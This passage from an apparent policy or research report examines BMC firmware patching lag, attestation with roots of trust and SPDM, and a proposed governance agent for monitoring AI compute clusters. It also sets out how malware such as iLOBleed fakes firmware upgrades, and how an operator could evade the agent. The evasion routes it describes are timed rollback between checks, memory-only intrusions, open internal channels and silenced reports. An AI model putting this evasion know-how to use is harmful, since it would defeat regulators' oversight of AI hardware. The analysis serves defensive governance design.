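Newer systems package several servers as trays in one rack. For racks with GB200 and GB300 chips, NVIDIA advises comparing the installed versions with the update package, doing a dry run, and installing the BMC package before the rest. The operator must cycle the tray's standby power after updating each component. The company's tool can update many trays at once, according to NVIDIA's *Simultaneously Updating the Firmware for Separate Rack Trays*, but the operator still has to power them off to activate the new firmware.

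### Why operators wait

Server downtime is a small part of the burden of updating. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists five releases, from 25.04.3 to 26.03.2, which span about a year if the numbers stand for year and month. At two hours each, installing all five would take a server out of service for ten hours, or just over 0.1 percent of the year.

Interrupting jobs costs far more, because a large training job runs on thousands of servers that have to stay synchronized, and taking out one can stop all the others. Suppose a job uses 1,000 servers and loses ten minutes each time the operator swaps a group of them for spares. If the operator updated the servers in 50 groups of 20, the job would lose 500 minutes, more than eight hours. With five groups of 200, it would lose only 50 minutes, but the operator would need 200 spare servers instead of 20. Meta describes the same trade-off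 and says choosing the group size carefully has greatly reduced its overhead. Meta also lets some AI services avoid maintenance interruptions where possible. The cheapest choice for an operator may be to wait for the job to finish, which could add weeks to the installation lag.

A bad update can also do more damage in a training cluster than elsewhere. A web company that loses a server can send its traffic to another, but in synchronised training one slow machine holds up all the rest. Meta says that "bad hosts are very bad." Engineers therefore have good reason not to update the firmware of a stable cluster during an important run.

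Dependencies between versions slow updates further, especially for operators who are already behind. To move a DGX H100 from either of the two oldest firmware releases to version 24.09.1, the operator must either install version 1.1.3 first or do a factory reset. The BMC also needs sufficiently recent firmware before it can update the server's solid-state drives and security chip.

Updates can also undo an operator's security settings. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B300, a newer machine, the power cycle near the end of the update resets the BMC's configuration and restores the factory username and password, which are the same on every unit and printed in the manual. The operator must then set a new password and re-enter the network address if it was fixed by hand. In a fleet of thousands, if the script that sets new passwords failed on 1 percent of machines, dozens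 of controllers would have the newest firmware and a password that anyone can look up. For GB200 systems, NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* warns that the update will disable the old "root" account, so management software that still uses it would lose access.

Finally, an operator may judge that a flaw is not urgent because an attacker cannot easily reach the controller. Cloudflare's management networks are accessible only within each data centre, through intermediate machines that check who is connecting, and the company disables the BMC's default accounts. Besides the steps mentioned earlier, such as turning off IPMI, Moore advises closing the internal channel between server and BMC and choosing an unusual username and a strong password. An operator worried about outside intruders can reasonably make these changes at once and leave the firmware for the next maintenance round,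 but this is much less reasonable if the intruder may already be on the management network.

### Measured installation lag and its substitutes

No public dataset appears to record how long the operator of a large fleet takes to install BMC updates after their release. Cloudflare says it tested and deployed Quanta's patch but gives no dates. According to Moore, the weakness involved, which is in the chips that many BMCs use, had been public since January 2019, but Cloudflare does not say when it learned that its own servers were affected. Meta reports that its gradual rollouts have been "very successful" but gives no success rate for any component.

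The closest measurement comes from *From ASIC to Fleet*, discussed earlier, in which one very large company cut a full rollout for network cards from more than 120 days to under four weeks. Like BMCs, network cards sit inside servers and have their own firmware. But a faulty card can cut a server off from its job, whereas a server can often keep working for a while with a faulty BMC. That might make operators bolder with BMC updates, or less interested in installing them at all.

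Broader statistics cover the exploited vulnerabilities in CISA's KEV catalogue, most of which don't involve BMCs. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. The Moody's study from the previous section found a median of 87 days, so estimates differ by a factor of two even for well-known flaws.

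The median of 43 days probably understates the typical delay. If organisations had not finished fixing 74 percent of the flaws, a median over all the flaws could not yet be calculated, because more than half had no completion time. The figure therefore presumably covers only completed fixes, which are likely to be the easier ones.

Applying it to BMCs creates two further problems, both of which make the general figures too optimistic for ordinary companies. KEV flaws get unusual attention because attackers are using them. Most BMC flaws get less publicity and have no comparable deadline, so operators probably take longer to patch them. An organisation's statistics also include only the vulnerable devices it knows about, and many organisations overlook their BMCs. A large operator with automatic rollouts could still do much better than 43 days, as the network-card case suggests.

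### What US rules require

The US government has issued voluntary guidance on BMCs and two binding directives that affect them. The guidance, published by the National Security Agency and CISA in 2023, advises organisations to secure passwords and settings, monitor the controller's integrity, install updates and isolate BMC connections on a separate virtual network (NSA, 2023). Neither agency appears to have measured how many organisations follow it.

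The first directive, BOD 23-02, came out a day before that guidance. It binds federal civilian agencies and covers systems that others host for them. An agency has 14 days from discovering a management interface on the public internet to take it offline or put a separate access control in front of it. An agency that can't meet the deadline must submit a remediation plan within the same 14 days. CISA's *BOD 23-02* implementation guidance names iLO and iDRAC as examples of such interfaces. Its list of network protocols omits IPMI but is explicitly not exhaustive. CISA scans for exposed interfaces and notifies agencies of any it finds.

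BOD 23-02 concerns only exposure, so a controller on an internal network complies however old its firmware is. The directive also does not require agencies to inventory their interfaces, although CISA expects them to have an inventory.

Censys (2023) made an outside check within about two weeks of the directive, examining more than 13,000 hosts belonging to over 50 federal organisations and sub-organisations. It found nearly 250 exposed web interfaces of network equipment. Most of the examples it gives are routers and firewalls. It also found several devices for managing servers remotely, but the ones it names are serial console servers, and it gives no count of BMCs. The result is a useful baseline for measuring compliance, but Censys did not report a second scan after the deadlines, and CISA does not seem to have published its own results.

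On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive on patching that replaced BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 (CISA, 2026). It did not replace BOD 23-02, which therefore appears to remain in force, although CISA has moved that directive's original press release to an archive of material that may be out of date. BOD 26-04 sets deadlines based on four questions: whether the device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. Tenable describes the scheme as having five levels.

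| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intrusion | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Certain other severe cases, such as an exposed device with an automatable flaw that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other KEV flaws and several serious flaws outside the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower risks, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed device |
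| Next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The first level applies whether or not the device is exposed. An agency that faced the AMI login bypass under these rules would probably have three days instead of three weeks to patch even a well-isolated controller. Three days is enough to run a two-hour procedure on many machines in parallel, but it leaves little time to try the update on a test group and roll it out gradually, the steps that stop a faulty update from disabling a whole fleet. The shorter deadline also does not reduce vendor lag.

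The intrusion check would also be awkward on a BMC. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the guidance recommends that within 24 hours of a KEV listing, operators save any data the device would lose when it powers down before applying the patch. Restarting the BMC to activate new firmware clears its memory, and ordinary security software runs on the server and cannot inspect the BMC.

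An agency may leave a low-risk flaw unpatched until the device's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. If the agency treats the server and its BMC as one asset, it could rebuild the server's operating system and record the flaw as fixed without updating the BMC's firmware.

The deadlines bind federal civilian agencies, and contractors only where a contract requires it. Agencies must meet them from 7 December 2026, so there is no compliance record yet. CISA tested the scheme on data from one large agency, where 1 percent of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day category and over 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. The test did not measure whether an agency could finish the work in time. Under the earlier BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress on KEV flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize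 Security Patches Based on Risk*.

Cloud companies that sell to the government face a stronger sanction. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, is making its own matching rules mandatory on the same day. Providers that have not adopted them can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. A provider can still miss a KEV deadline for valid technical reasons, and it can sometimes reduce the risk of a flaw by other means instead of fully fixing it. None of these rules apply to an AI company that does not offer a certified service to the government, however many GPUs it owns.

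### Whether AI clusters are better maintained

Most of the evidence on neglected controllers comes from ordinary company servers, and the largest AI operators differ from ordinary companies in ways that should help them keep firmware current. They have engineers who only maintain servers, and software to schedule the work. Their machines are new, so makers still support them. They also have reasons to update besides security, which the owner of an old iLO 4 in an office server room lacks. Meta says that firmware upgrades give it new features and lower failure rates, and that keeping servers consistent makes faults easier to find.

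Some of these companies can also find or fix flaws themselves. Cloudflare builds its own OpenBMC firmware, including for GPU servers. CoreWeave's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, discovered the command injection flaw mentioned in the previous section. CoreWeave's supplier, Supermicro, lists 23 affected boards, many from its current X14 and H14 generations. When Supermicro published its notice, it had written the fixed firmware but was still validating it on those boards. Although CoreWeave had found the flaw first, it had to wait for Supermicro's fix unless it could protect its servers in some other way.

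This dependence on suppliers limits these advantages. Moore describes OpenBMC as the likely future of the field and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud operators among its users. A flaw in the shared code could affect most of a new AI cluster at once, even if the servers come from several makers. An operator that builds its own firmware can install a fix sooner, but it has to notice the fix first, and OpenBMC's maintainers have fixed flaws without announcing them.

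Operators also have more reason to delay updates on AI clusters than on ordinary servers, because an interruption idles so much expensive equipment. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the operator uses its machines. Meta's trains suit a fleet with thousands of separate jobs and some spare capacity. A company that devotes a whole cluster to one training run can less easily take servers out in turn, and may update them all between runs instead. Its installation lag could then be as long as the run.

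Smaller GPU clouds may rent out the same current hardware as the largest companies without comparable staff or tools. Lava found factory passwords at one such provider, which suggests that some lack even basic precautions. Many rent out whole servers, giving each customer full control of the operating system. On many machines that control extends to the BMC through the internal channel, so one customer could alter the controller and leave it that way for the next. Moore notes that providers of this kind disable the channel, but does not say how many do.

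Findings about firmware flaws and vendor lag on ordinary servers apply to AI clusters with little change, because much of the code comes from the same suppliers. Findings about forgotten controllers and years-old firmware probably exaggerate the problem at the largest operators. A lag of weeks to a few months is a more plausible guess for them, though it is based mainly on one company's network cards. There is no comparable evidence for smaller GPU clouds, which may be more like ordinary company servers.

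## Whether a controller's report of its own firmware can be trusted

iLOBleed, the malware mentioned earlier that faked firmware upgrades, shows why a version number supplied by the controller is not proof. The Tehran security company Amnpardaz described it in December 2021, after finding it in the firmware of HPE iLO 4 controllers at organisations in Iran.

### iLOBleed

According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which attackers added a malicious module to the iLO firmware, where it survived reinstalling the server's operating system. They used it to wipe the server's disks and set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, perhaps to destroy the data again if an administrator rebuilt the machine. Amnpardaz considered the repeated wiping a blatant mistake because it draws attention to malware that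 someone had taken great trouble to hide.

SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz's finding that the malware faked firmware upgrades, producing the right messages and log entries and displaying the exact new version number without installing anything. But HPE had redesigned iLO's web pages between versions, and Eclypsium pointed out that an infected controller that reported version 2.55 still had the login page of version 2.30. Amnpardaz told owners to look for this mismatch and warned that the attackers might remove it later.

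HPE's customer notice, reposted by BugZero (2022), traces iLOBleed to CVE-2017-12542, the login bypass that HPE fixed in 2017, about three years before the first sighting. The Record, however, reports that nobody knew how the attackers first installed the malware, and that they might have used an old iLO flaw or moved to the controller from a server they already controlled.

In a 2022 thread on HPE's customer forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit*, a user writing on behalf of Amnpardaz disputed that patching had solved the problem. According to the user, malware already on the controller simulates the upgrade, and an attacker can also install older firmware on a clean, fully patched controller, infect it and make it show the newer version again. The user added that these attacks had affected fully patched servers up to Gen10, although Amnpardaz had found the implant itself only on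 iLO 4. HPE says that iLO 5, the Gen10 controller, is not affected. Both statements could be true if the attackers reached Gen10 servers without leaving this implant there, but the post gives no details.

Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* explains that owners cannot read the firmware directly, so the researchers used old flaws to copy it. Amnpardaz then gave owners a way to examine it by releasing an open-source tool that copies the firmware and compares it with a list of genuine versions, according to Padvish's *What is iLO?*. Comparing the contents is far better than comparing version numbers, but a method that relies on old flaws may fail on a controller whose owner has patched them. In principle, malware that can fake an upgrade could also supply a clean copy of the firmware.

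### Cloudborne

An experiment that Eclypsium published in February 2019 shows that altered firmware can also pass from one user of a server to the next. Its researchers rented a whole physical server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and confirmed that its Supermicro BMC had the latest firmware, version 3.72. They changed one bit of the firmware, inside a comment in a text file, then installed the altered version and created an extra administrator account on the BMC. Then they returned the server and used another account to rent machines until they received the same one, which they recognised by its serial number.

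IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered bit. The BMC's logs and root password also remained, so a new customer could read about the previous customer's activity, and an earlier customer who had learned the password could use it again. The altered firmware presumably still reported version 3.72, because changing a comment doesn't change the version number.

Eclypsium tested one server at one provider and made only a harmless change, but the test showed that the BMC accepted firmware its maker had not written and that IBM's process did not replace it. IBM issued a firmware update and rated the problem low severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10.

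Reinstalling the firmware between customers would have erased Eclypsium's change, but it might not remove malware like iLOBleed if the provider installs the firmware through the controller's own update function. The provider would need to write to the flash chip another way, or have hardware that independently checks the result.

### Measuring firmware from outside it

A root of trust provides such a check. It is hardware, with a small amount of fixed code, that examines the firmware before it runs and that the firmware can't alter. For attestation, the process has five steps:

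1. When the controller starts, the root of trust reads the firmware from flash and computes its hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. This hash is the measurement.
2. The root of trust stores the measurement where the firmware cannot overwrite it, and then lets the firmware run.
3. A verifier, which is a program on someone else's computer, sends the controller a random number that it has never used before.
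4. The root of trust signs the measurement and the random number together, using a private key that the firmware cannot read. The controller returns the signature with certificates that link the key to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, then looks for the measurement in its list of approved versions.

For firmware F and random number n, the controller returns the measurement m = H(F) and the signature s = Sign(k, m, n), where H is the hash function and k is the private key. Malicious firmware can withhold these, but without k it cannot produce a valid signature for a different measurement. It also can't reuse an old response, because the old signature covers a different random number.

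Checking the firmware's hash against a list of known hashes would have exposed both alterations. The hash of the infected iLO firmware would have matched neither version 2.30 nor version 2.55, and Eclypsium's one-bit change would have produced a hash that wasn't on any list. The verifier also needs a record of which certificate belongs to which server, because otherwise an operator could have a clean controller respond in place of an altered one.

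The five steps depend on the root of trust being separate from the firmware. Many controllers have weaker protection because the running firmware checks its own updates. Moore's 2026 audit found several such checks that failed. One vendor's check used only a checksum, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes. Another vendor's check read its verification key from a file that an attacker could replace. Moore did not name either vendor.

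### Standards for roots of trust and attestation

The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), finalised in 2018, sets three general aims: protection against unauthorised firmware changes, detection of any that occur, and recovery to a sound state. It covers BMCs, network cards, GPUs and power supplies that have their own firmware. A server can partly meet these aims without attestation. For example, a root of trust may refuse to start unsigned firmware, which protects the owner but gives an outside party no evidence.

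The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, covers the messages in steps 3 to 5. It defines how one device requests another's certificates and measurements. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made the specifications an international standard in February, which may make them easier to require in contracts.

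A product can "support SPDM" without being able to prove anything about its firmware. DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, version 1.4 (May 2025), requires a device to state its protocol version, capabilities and algorithms, and to report errors. Returning certificates, returning measurements and signing measurements are all optional. The specification also leaves it to others to decide which measurements are acceptable.

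Caliptra is an open-source root-of-trust design, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that chip makers can build into their processors instead of designing their own. Because it is circuitry, a firmware update cannot add it to a BMC chip made without it, such as the AST2600 on Supermicro's recent boards. A server maker can put a separate root-of-trust chip on the board instead.

### What servers support in 2026

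SPDM support is easiest to confirm for NVIDIA's networking products. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025) lists the ConnectX-7 network card and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor and BMC. NVIDIA's companion documentation (2025) lists the commands for fetching certificates and measurements, and gives a capability setting that means the devices can sign the measurements. An administrator can also request measurements from a BlueField card's BMC through Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*.

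These documents cover the network cards, whereas a governance agent would run on the server's main BMC. NVIDIA's DGX servers have root-of-trust chips, but a chip that checks firmware before it runs does not necessarily sign measurements for outsiders. Eclypsium notes that HPE has had a hardware root of trust since iLO 5, but this may not sign measurements for outsiders either. Employees of HPE, Dell and Lenovo contributed to the SPDM specification, which suggests interest but does not show that the companies' servers support it. There seems to be no public list of which server models will give an outside party a signed measurement of the main BMC's firmware, so a regulator would have to ask each maker and test the answer.

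In OpenBMC, the BMC often uses SPDM to check other devices rather than to prove its own firmware. The *SPDM Guide*, an unofficial tutorial, describes how the BMC verifies the server's GPUs, network cards and storage devices this way. A governance agent could use this to confirm that a server contains genuine GPUs with approved firmware. But if the BMC checks the GPU's response itself and sends out only the result, an intruder in the BMC can change that result. A remote verifier should therefore choose the random number for the challenge and receive the GPU's full signed response, with the BMC only relaying the messages.

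### Controllers without a root of trust

A remote check cannot establish which firmware an iLO 4 is running. According to Secplicity, iLO 4 and earlier generations lack a secure boot process with a trusted key built into the hardware. Any program that measured the firmware would be part of the firmware, so malware could replace the program and report the expected hash. Many of these controllers are still in service.

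An owner can still gather weaker evidence. The mismatched login page exposed iLOBleed, and Eclypsium advises collecting the controller's audit logs early and watching for inconsistent behaviour. Such signs may reveal an infection, but their absence does little to rule one out, because a careful attacker would avoid leaving any. Reading the flash chip with external equipment gives much stronger evidence, but someone has to open the server, and the result holds only until the firmware next changes. This might be practical for an inspector sampling a few dozen machines, but hardly as a weekly check on thousands.

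### Older versions with valid signatures

A maker's signature shows that the maker produced the firmware, and it remains valid after someone finds a flaw in that version. An attacker who can install an older version may therefore bring the flaw back without forging a signature. Supermicro's vulnerable releases, for example, still carry valid signatures.

A root of trust doesn't prevent this by itself. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists a 2018 flaw that let attackers bypass iLO 5's secure boot and another that let them bypass the signature check on updates. Eclypsium warns that iLO 5 systems are at risk if they let an attacker downgrade to vulnerable firmware. Gen10 servers have a setting that blocks such downgrades, but SecurityWeek reports that it is off by default, and earlier generations don't have it.

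To block rollback, the root of trust can store a minimum version number that can only be raised, and prevent any older firmware from starting. Operators can reasonably object to this, because if a new release made some of their servers unmanageable, they would have to wait for another release instead of returning to the previous one. This may be why HPE leaves the setting off.

Attestation identifies the exact firmware version, so a verifier can reject an old release by removing it from its list of approved versions. However, it covers only the version running at the time of the check. If a verifier checks a controller at noon every day, an operator could install a flawed version at one o'clock, use the flaw to alter the governance agent's records, and restore the approved version the next morning. Every noon check would correctly show the approved version. Checking at random times would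 make this riskier for the operator. Including a restart count in the signed response would too, because two unexplained restarts would show that something had happened, but neither measure would reveal which version had run between checks.

### Changes after the controller starts

The random number in the verifier's request proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurement may be months old. The root of trust took it when the BMC last started, and a BMC can run for as long as the server has mains power. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the running firmware can work entirely in the controller's memory. The copy in flash then stays the same, so the root of trust keeps signing the same measurement.

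The SPDM specification allows a device to derive a signing key from its firmware measurement, so that altered firmware receives a different key. If the running firmware holds the original key, an intruder could copy it, then sign statements that the controller is still running that version, even after an update.

Restarting the BMC before each check removes a program that exists only in memory, and on many servers this doesn't interrupt the main processor. But a restart doesn't remove changes that the controller stores outside the firmware. Moore found that an administrator can restore an unsigned configuration backup containing a program that runs at every start (CVE-2026-65221). The change survives a factory reset and worked on about four generations of one product line. It requires no new firmware, so if the root of trust measures only the firmware image, the hash would still be correct.

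Settings need to be measured as well as firmware. NIST's draft counts important settings as critical data that needs protection, SPDM allows a measurement to cover configuration, and the attestation specification from the Open Compute Foundation, an industry group for data centre hardware, includes requirements on security-relevant settings and on when to measure. Measuring settings is harder than measuring firmware, because servers with the same firmware share one correct hash, but each has its own network address and perhaps its own accounts, so no single approved hash could match the full settings of every server. Someone must decide which settings matter and have the controller report those separately.

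DMTF also defines a notice that a device can send when one of its measurements changes. A verifier would then learn of a change sooner, as long as hardware outside the intruder's control took the new measurement. If the BMC's own operating system took it, the intruder could suppress the notice.

### The server administrator's access to the controller

The previous problems require a flaw or an old version, but on many designs an administrator of the server's operating system needs neither, because the internal channel between server and BMC requires no BMC password. According to Moore, OpenBMC runs every command sent over this channel with full administrator rights, even commands that create BMC accounts and change their passwords. OpenBMC has a filter that limits the channel to listed commands, but the operator has to turn it on. Lenovo lets the operator set the level of access.

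The same channel can deliver new firmware. Eclypsium notes that the only obstacle then is the BMC's own signature check, which some controllers lack and others perform badly. Amnpardaz similarly noted that iLOBleed could infect a controller from the server even with the management cable unplugged.

On some older chips, including the ASPEED AST2400 and AST2500, the server can directly read and write the BMC's memory, as Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledges. BMC firmware can switch this access off, but the chips ship with it on. While it is on, software on the server can alter a governance agent as it runs, without logging in to the controller or changing the measured firmware.

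Attestation deals with only part of this. If the server's administrator installs unapproved firmware, the next measurement shows it. New accounts, changed settings and alterations in memory would not affect a measurement of the firmware image, so a valid response does not establish who controls the BMC. The NIST draft notes in general terms that strong protection of settings can be hard to design because operating systems and drivers are designed to change them, and that an attacker can use a permitted interface to make valid but harmful changes.

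The operator can close the internal channel to block outside intruders. But an operator who wants to evade a governance agent is normally the server's administrator and has reason to leave the channel open. A governing party would need evidence that the channel had stayed closed since the last start, which means measuring that setting too and preventing the operator from reopening it.

### A valid measurement of a flawed version

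Suppose a controller has a sound root of trust and a regulator's verifier checks it on 10 March. The signature is valid, the random number is the one the verifier just sent, and the measurement matches version 5.1, which is on the approved list. On 3 March, however, a researcher disclosed a login bypass in version 5.1, and the maker has not yet released a fix.

The verifier can conclude that a device with the certified key responded and that it loaded exactly version 5.1 at its last start, so the firmware it loaded contained the flaw. The measurement doesn't cover the network or the settings, which determine whether outsiders can reach the flaw. The verifier also has no grounds to blame the operator, because there is no fix to install.

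The verifier cannot conclude from a passed check that the controller is uncompromised. Suppose 1,000 controllers run version 5.1 and intruders have taken over 20 of them. On ten, the intruders altered the firmware in flash and restarted the controller, so those fail the check. On the other ten, they worked only in memory, so those pass along with the 980 clean controllers. So 10 of the 990 controllers that pass, about 1 percent, are compromised. The check has halved the number of undetected intrusions, but it does not identify the ten that remain. If all 20 intruders had stayed in memory, the check would have detected none of them.

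Now suppose that the maker releases version 5.2 on 17 March and the verifier receives a valid measurement of it on 20 March. By then the controller has restarted with firmware that lacks the flaw, and the restart has cleared anything that existed only in memory. An intruder might still have an account on the BMC, benefit from a changed setting, or control the server and its internal channel. The new measurement also doesn't show whether the controller was compromised before the update. Someone else might have controlled the BMC when it supplied the power readings that a governance agent signed between 3 March and the restart, so the regulator would need to check them against another source, such as the electricity meter.

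## Keeping a governance agent current across an installed base

Tracking one flaw in one controller is fairly simple, but a governing party would have to track every new flaw in every server it oversees, for as long as the servers run. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many controllers would have a known, unfixed flaw on a typical day.

### A model of open flaws

Suppose that researchers disclose serious flaws in a given make of BMC firmware at a rate of r per year. The maker releases each fix L years after disclosure, and operators take a further T years on average to install it. Each flaw then stays open on a controller for L + T years on average, so a controller has r(L + T) open flaws at a typical moment. If disclosures come at random and the delays are independent of one another, the chance of having none is exp(−r(L + T)), by the standard formula for random events (the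 Poisson distribution). The share of supported controllers with at least one open known flaw is therefore about

1 − exp(−r(L + T))

Nobody has measured r for BMC firmware, so this example assumes two serious flaws a year. If vendor lag is 60 days and mean installation lag is 90, L + T is 150 days, or 0.41 years, and the share is 1 − exp(−0.82), or 56 percent. If both lags are 14 days, the share is 14 percent.

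A real fleet may also include controllers past end of support. If these make up 10 percent of the fleet and all of them are vulnerable, the first result rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.56, or 60 percent.

| Vendor lag | Mean installation lag | Supported controllers with an open flaw | Whole fleet, with 10% past end of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 90 days | 56% | 60% |
| 14 days | 90 days | 43% | 49% |
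| 60 days | 14 days | 33% | 40% |
| 14 days | 14 days | 14% | 23% |

The results depend heavily on r, the number of flaws per year. With the longer lags, one flaw a year would leave 34 percent of supported controllers vulnerable, and four would leave 81 percent. If AI tools keep speeding up the discovery of flaws, operators will have to patch faster to keep the vulnerable share from rising.

These percentages are averages over time. Controllers that run the same firmware all become vulnerable on the day of disclosure, and operators can do nothing until the vendor releases a fix. With two flaws a year and a vendor lag of 60 days, at least one flaw would have no fix about 28 percent of the time. No rule about installing updates could bring the average below that.

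The assumption of independent delays is not quite right, because firmware releases are normally cumulative and one update may close several flaws, but this makes little difference. An operator who installs the newest release every 180 days also has a mean installation lag of 90 days, and the share is 54 percent instead of 56. Disclosure in batches matters more. If researchers always disclosed each year's two flaws together and makers fixed them together, the share would fall to 34 percent. However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that the first fix works, which was not true of Supermicro's update check, and in leaving out undisclosed flaws.

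To compromise a vulnerable controller, an intruder also has to reach it and choose to attack it. If intruders could reach 2 percent of a fleet, and those controllers were patched at the same rate as the rest, about 1.1 percent of the fleet would be both reachable and vulnerable in the case where 56 percent of controllers are vulnerable.

### Keeping intruders out

The operator and the governing party both want to keep outside intruders out. Faster patching lowers the share of controllers that are vulnerable, and isolation lowers the share that an intruder can reach. Isolation also helps controllers past end of support, which get no new patches.

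A governance agent could help keep firmware current, because it has to record the version on every controller to report on its own firmware, and many companies lack such an inventory. A regulator that saw the same unpatched flaw on thousands of machines could press the server maker for a fix. The regulator would have to guard the combined list closely, because it would show an intruder which data centres were vulnerable and to what.

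The agent also adds code that may have flaws and a connection to someone outside the company. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder persistent, hidden access to a whole fleet. A central service that could send commands to agents at many companies would be an even more attractive target, since a single break-in might stop AI clusters across a country. An agent that only sends reports is safer, as long as the firmware gives it few rights. If it runs with full administrator rights, an intruder who takes it over can switch the server off, even if the agent was designed only to send reports.

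### When the operator wants the flaw

The formula is little use against an operator who wants to evade the agent, because that operator will choose the longest installation delay the rules allow. The average share of vulnerable controllers also matters less than whether a usable flaw turns up. At two serious flaws a year, the chance of at least one in any year is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 percent. The operator already has an administrator login to every controller and could use the same flaw on every machine of that model, whereas an intruder would first have to find a way to reach each one.

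The operator can also look for flaws privately. Moore's 2026 audit shows how much one researcher with language models can find, and CoreWeave's security team has already found a flaw in its supplier's BMC firmware. A company that kept such a flaw secret would face no update deadline, because the maker wouldn't know about it.

The operator often would not need a flaw, because it runs the management network and can block the agent's reports and blame a fault. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 controllers are silent on a typical day because of repairs, restarts and broken cables. If the operator silenced another 20, the total would rise from 100 to 120, which could easily be ordinary variation. The governing party would have to watch for machines that were silent unusually often or at suspicious times.

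An operator that controls the update schedule can delay an update and cite a long training run as the reason. Honest operators also postpone updates during long runs, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a particular run had to continue.

The operator also controls the server whose activity the agent is supposed to report. Researchers have found the same problem with readings from the GPU. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that such readings can reliably reveal language-model training when the operator cooperates, but that software under the operator's control collects them. It calls for tamper-resistant ways to read the data and attested channels to carry it. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the server and the GPU may both be untrustworthy, and instead measure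 how the GPU's timing and memory behave under load. Neither paper is about BMCs, but an agent on a BMC would have the same difficulty whenever its readings came through components the operator could alter.

How much this matters depends on what the operator stands to lose. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a think-tank report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A company that would face prosecution if caught might hesitate to tamper with thousands of controllers, because many employees would have to keep quiet. A government that no longer cared about detection would remove the BMC agent, which would then offer almost nothing beyond the warning that reports had stopped.

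### Inside the vendor's firmware or separate from it

The governing party could ask each server maker to build the agent into its BMC firmware. The maker's signature would then cover the agent, and a measurement of the firmware image would include it. But every correction to the agent would have to go through each maker's usual process, including testing on each model, so servers from different makers might run different versions of the agent at the same time.

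Alternatively, the agent could be a separate program that the governing party signs and updates itself. Fixes would arrive sooner, and the same version could run on many makes of controller. However, this would add a second route for installing code on the BMC, with its own signing key, which an intruder might steal. The agent would also still depend on the vendor's firmware underneath, and even an up-to-date agent would not protect against a login bypass in that firmware.

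Suppose the agent adds one serious flaw every two years. In the model, the share of vulnerable controllers rises from 56 to 64 percent if the agent's fixes ship with the vendor's firmware and take the same 150 days, but only to 58 percent if a separate update closes each flaw within 28 days. Updating the agent separately therefore leaves fewer controllers vulnerable, as long as the second update route doesn't itself introduce many more flaws.

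The parties to an international agreement would also have to decide who may approve an update. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, suggested compliance firmware that several parties sign and renew through periodic broadcasts. In Petrie and Aarne's more detailed design, a guarantee processor would accept an update only if k of n named parties had validly signed it. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a setting within agreed limits might require a smaller majority. Requiring several signatures would protect operators from a single government that might impose harsh restrictions or insert a back door.

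Requiring the parties to examine and sign each fix could also delay urgent repairs. If this took 30 days, that time would be added to vendor lag. A state that had discovered how to exploit the flaw would have a reason to prolong the review. The parties could agree in advance on a faster procedure for small security fixes, but they would then need a way to check that an update submitted as a small security fix contained no other changes.

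### Permission that expires

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between updates for reporting and updates for enforcement. If a device only reports what it has done, voluntary updates are enough, because the attestation includes which set of rules the device was applying, and the recipient can disregard a report from an old version. But if the device has to enforce a new rule, voluntary updates fail, because an operator who dislikes the rule can decline to install it.

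Several proposals would therefore have a chip's permission to run expire. CNAS describes a hardened security module on each AI chip that keeps the chip from running unless its firmware is valid and up to date, so users would have to install patches. The module could also require a current operating licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for such licences, which a chip maker could add by firmware update to AI chips already sold. Each licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number to prevent reuse, and counts down the cycles as it runs. At zero it stops until it receives another licence.

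Petrie's design also blocks rollback with a stored minimum version number. But Petrie notes that if a signed release has a flaw, the owner of a chip whose stored minimum is still below that release can keep using the flaw indefinitely. Petrie proposes that the maker fix the flaw and that owners install the fix and raise the minimum, but an evasive owner would do neither. Petrie and Aarne's later design writes a minimum firmware version into every licence, so a chip on older firmware stops when it loads its next licence.

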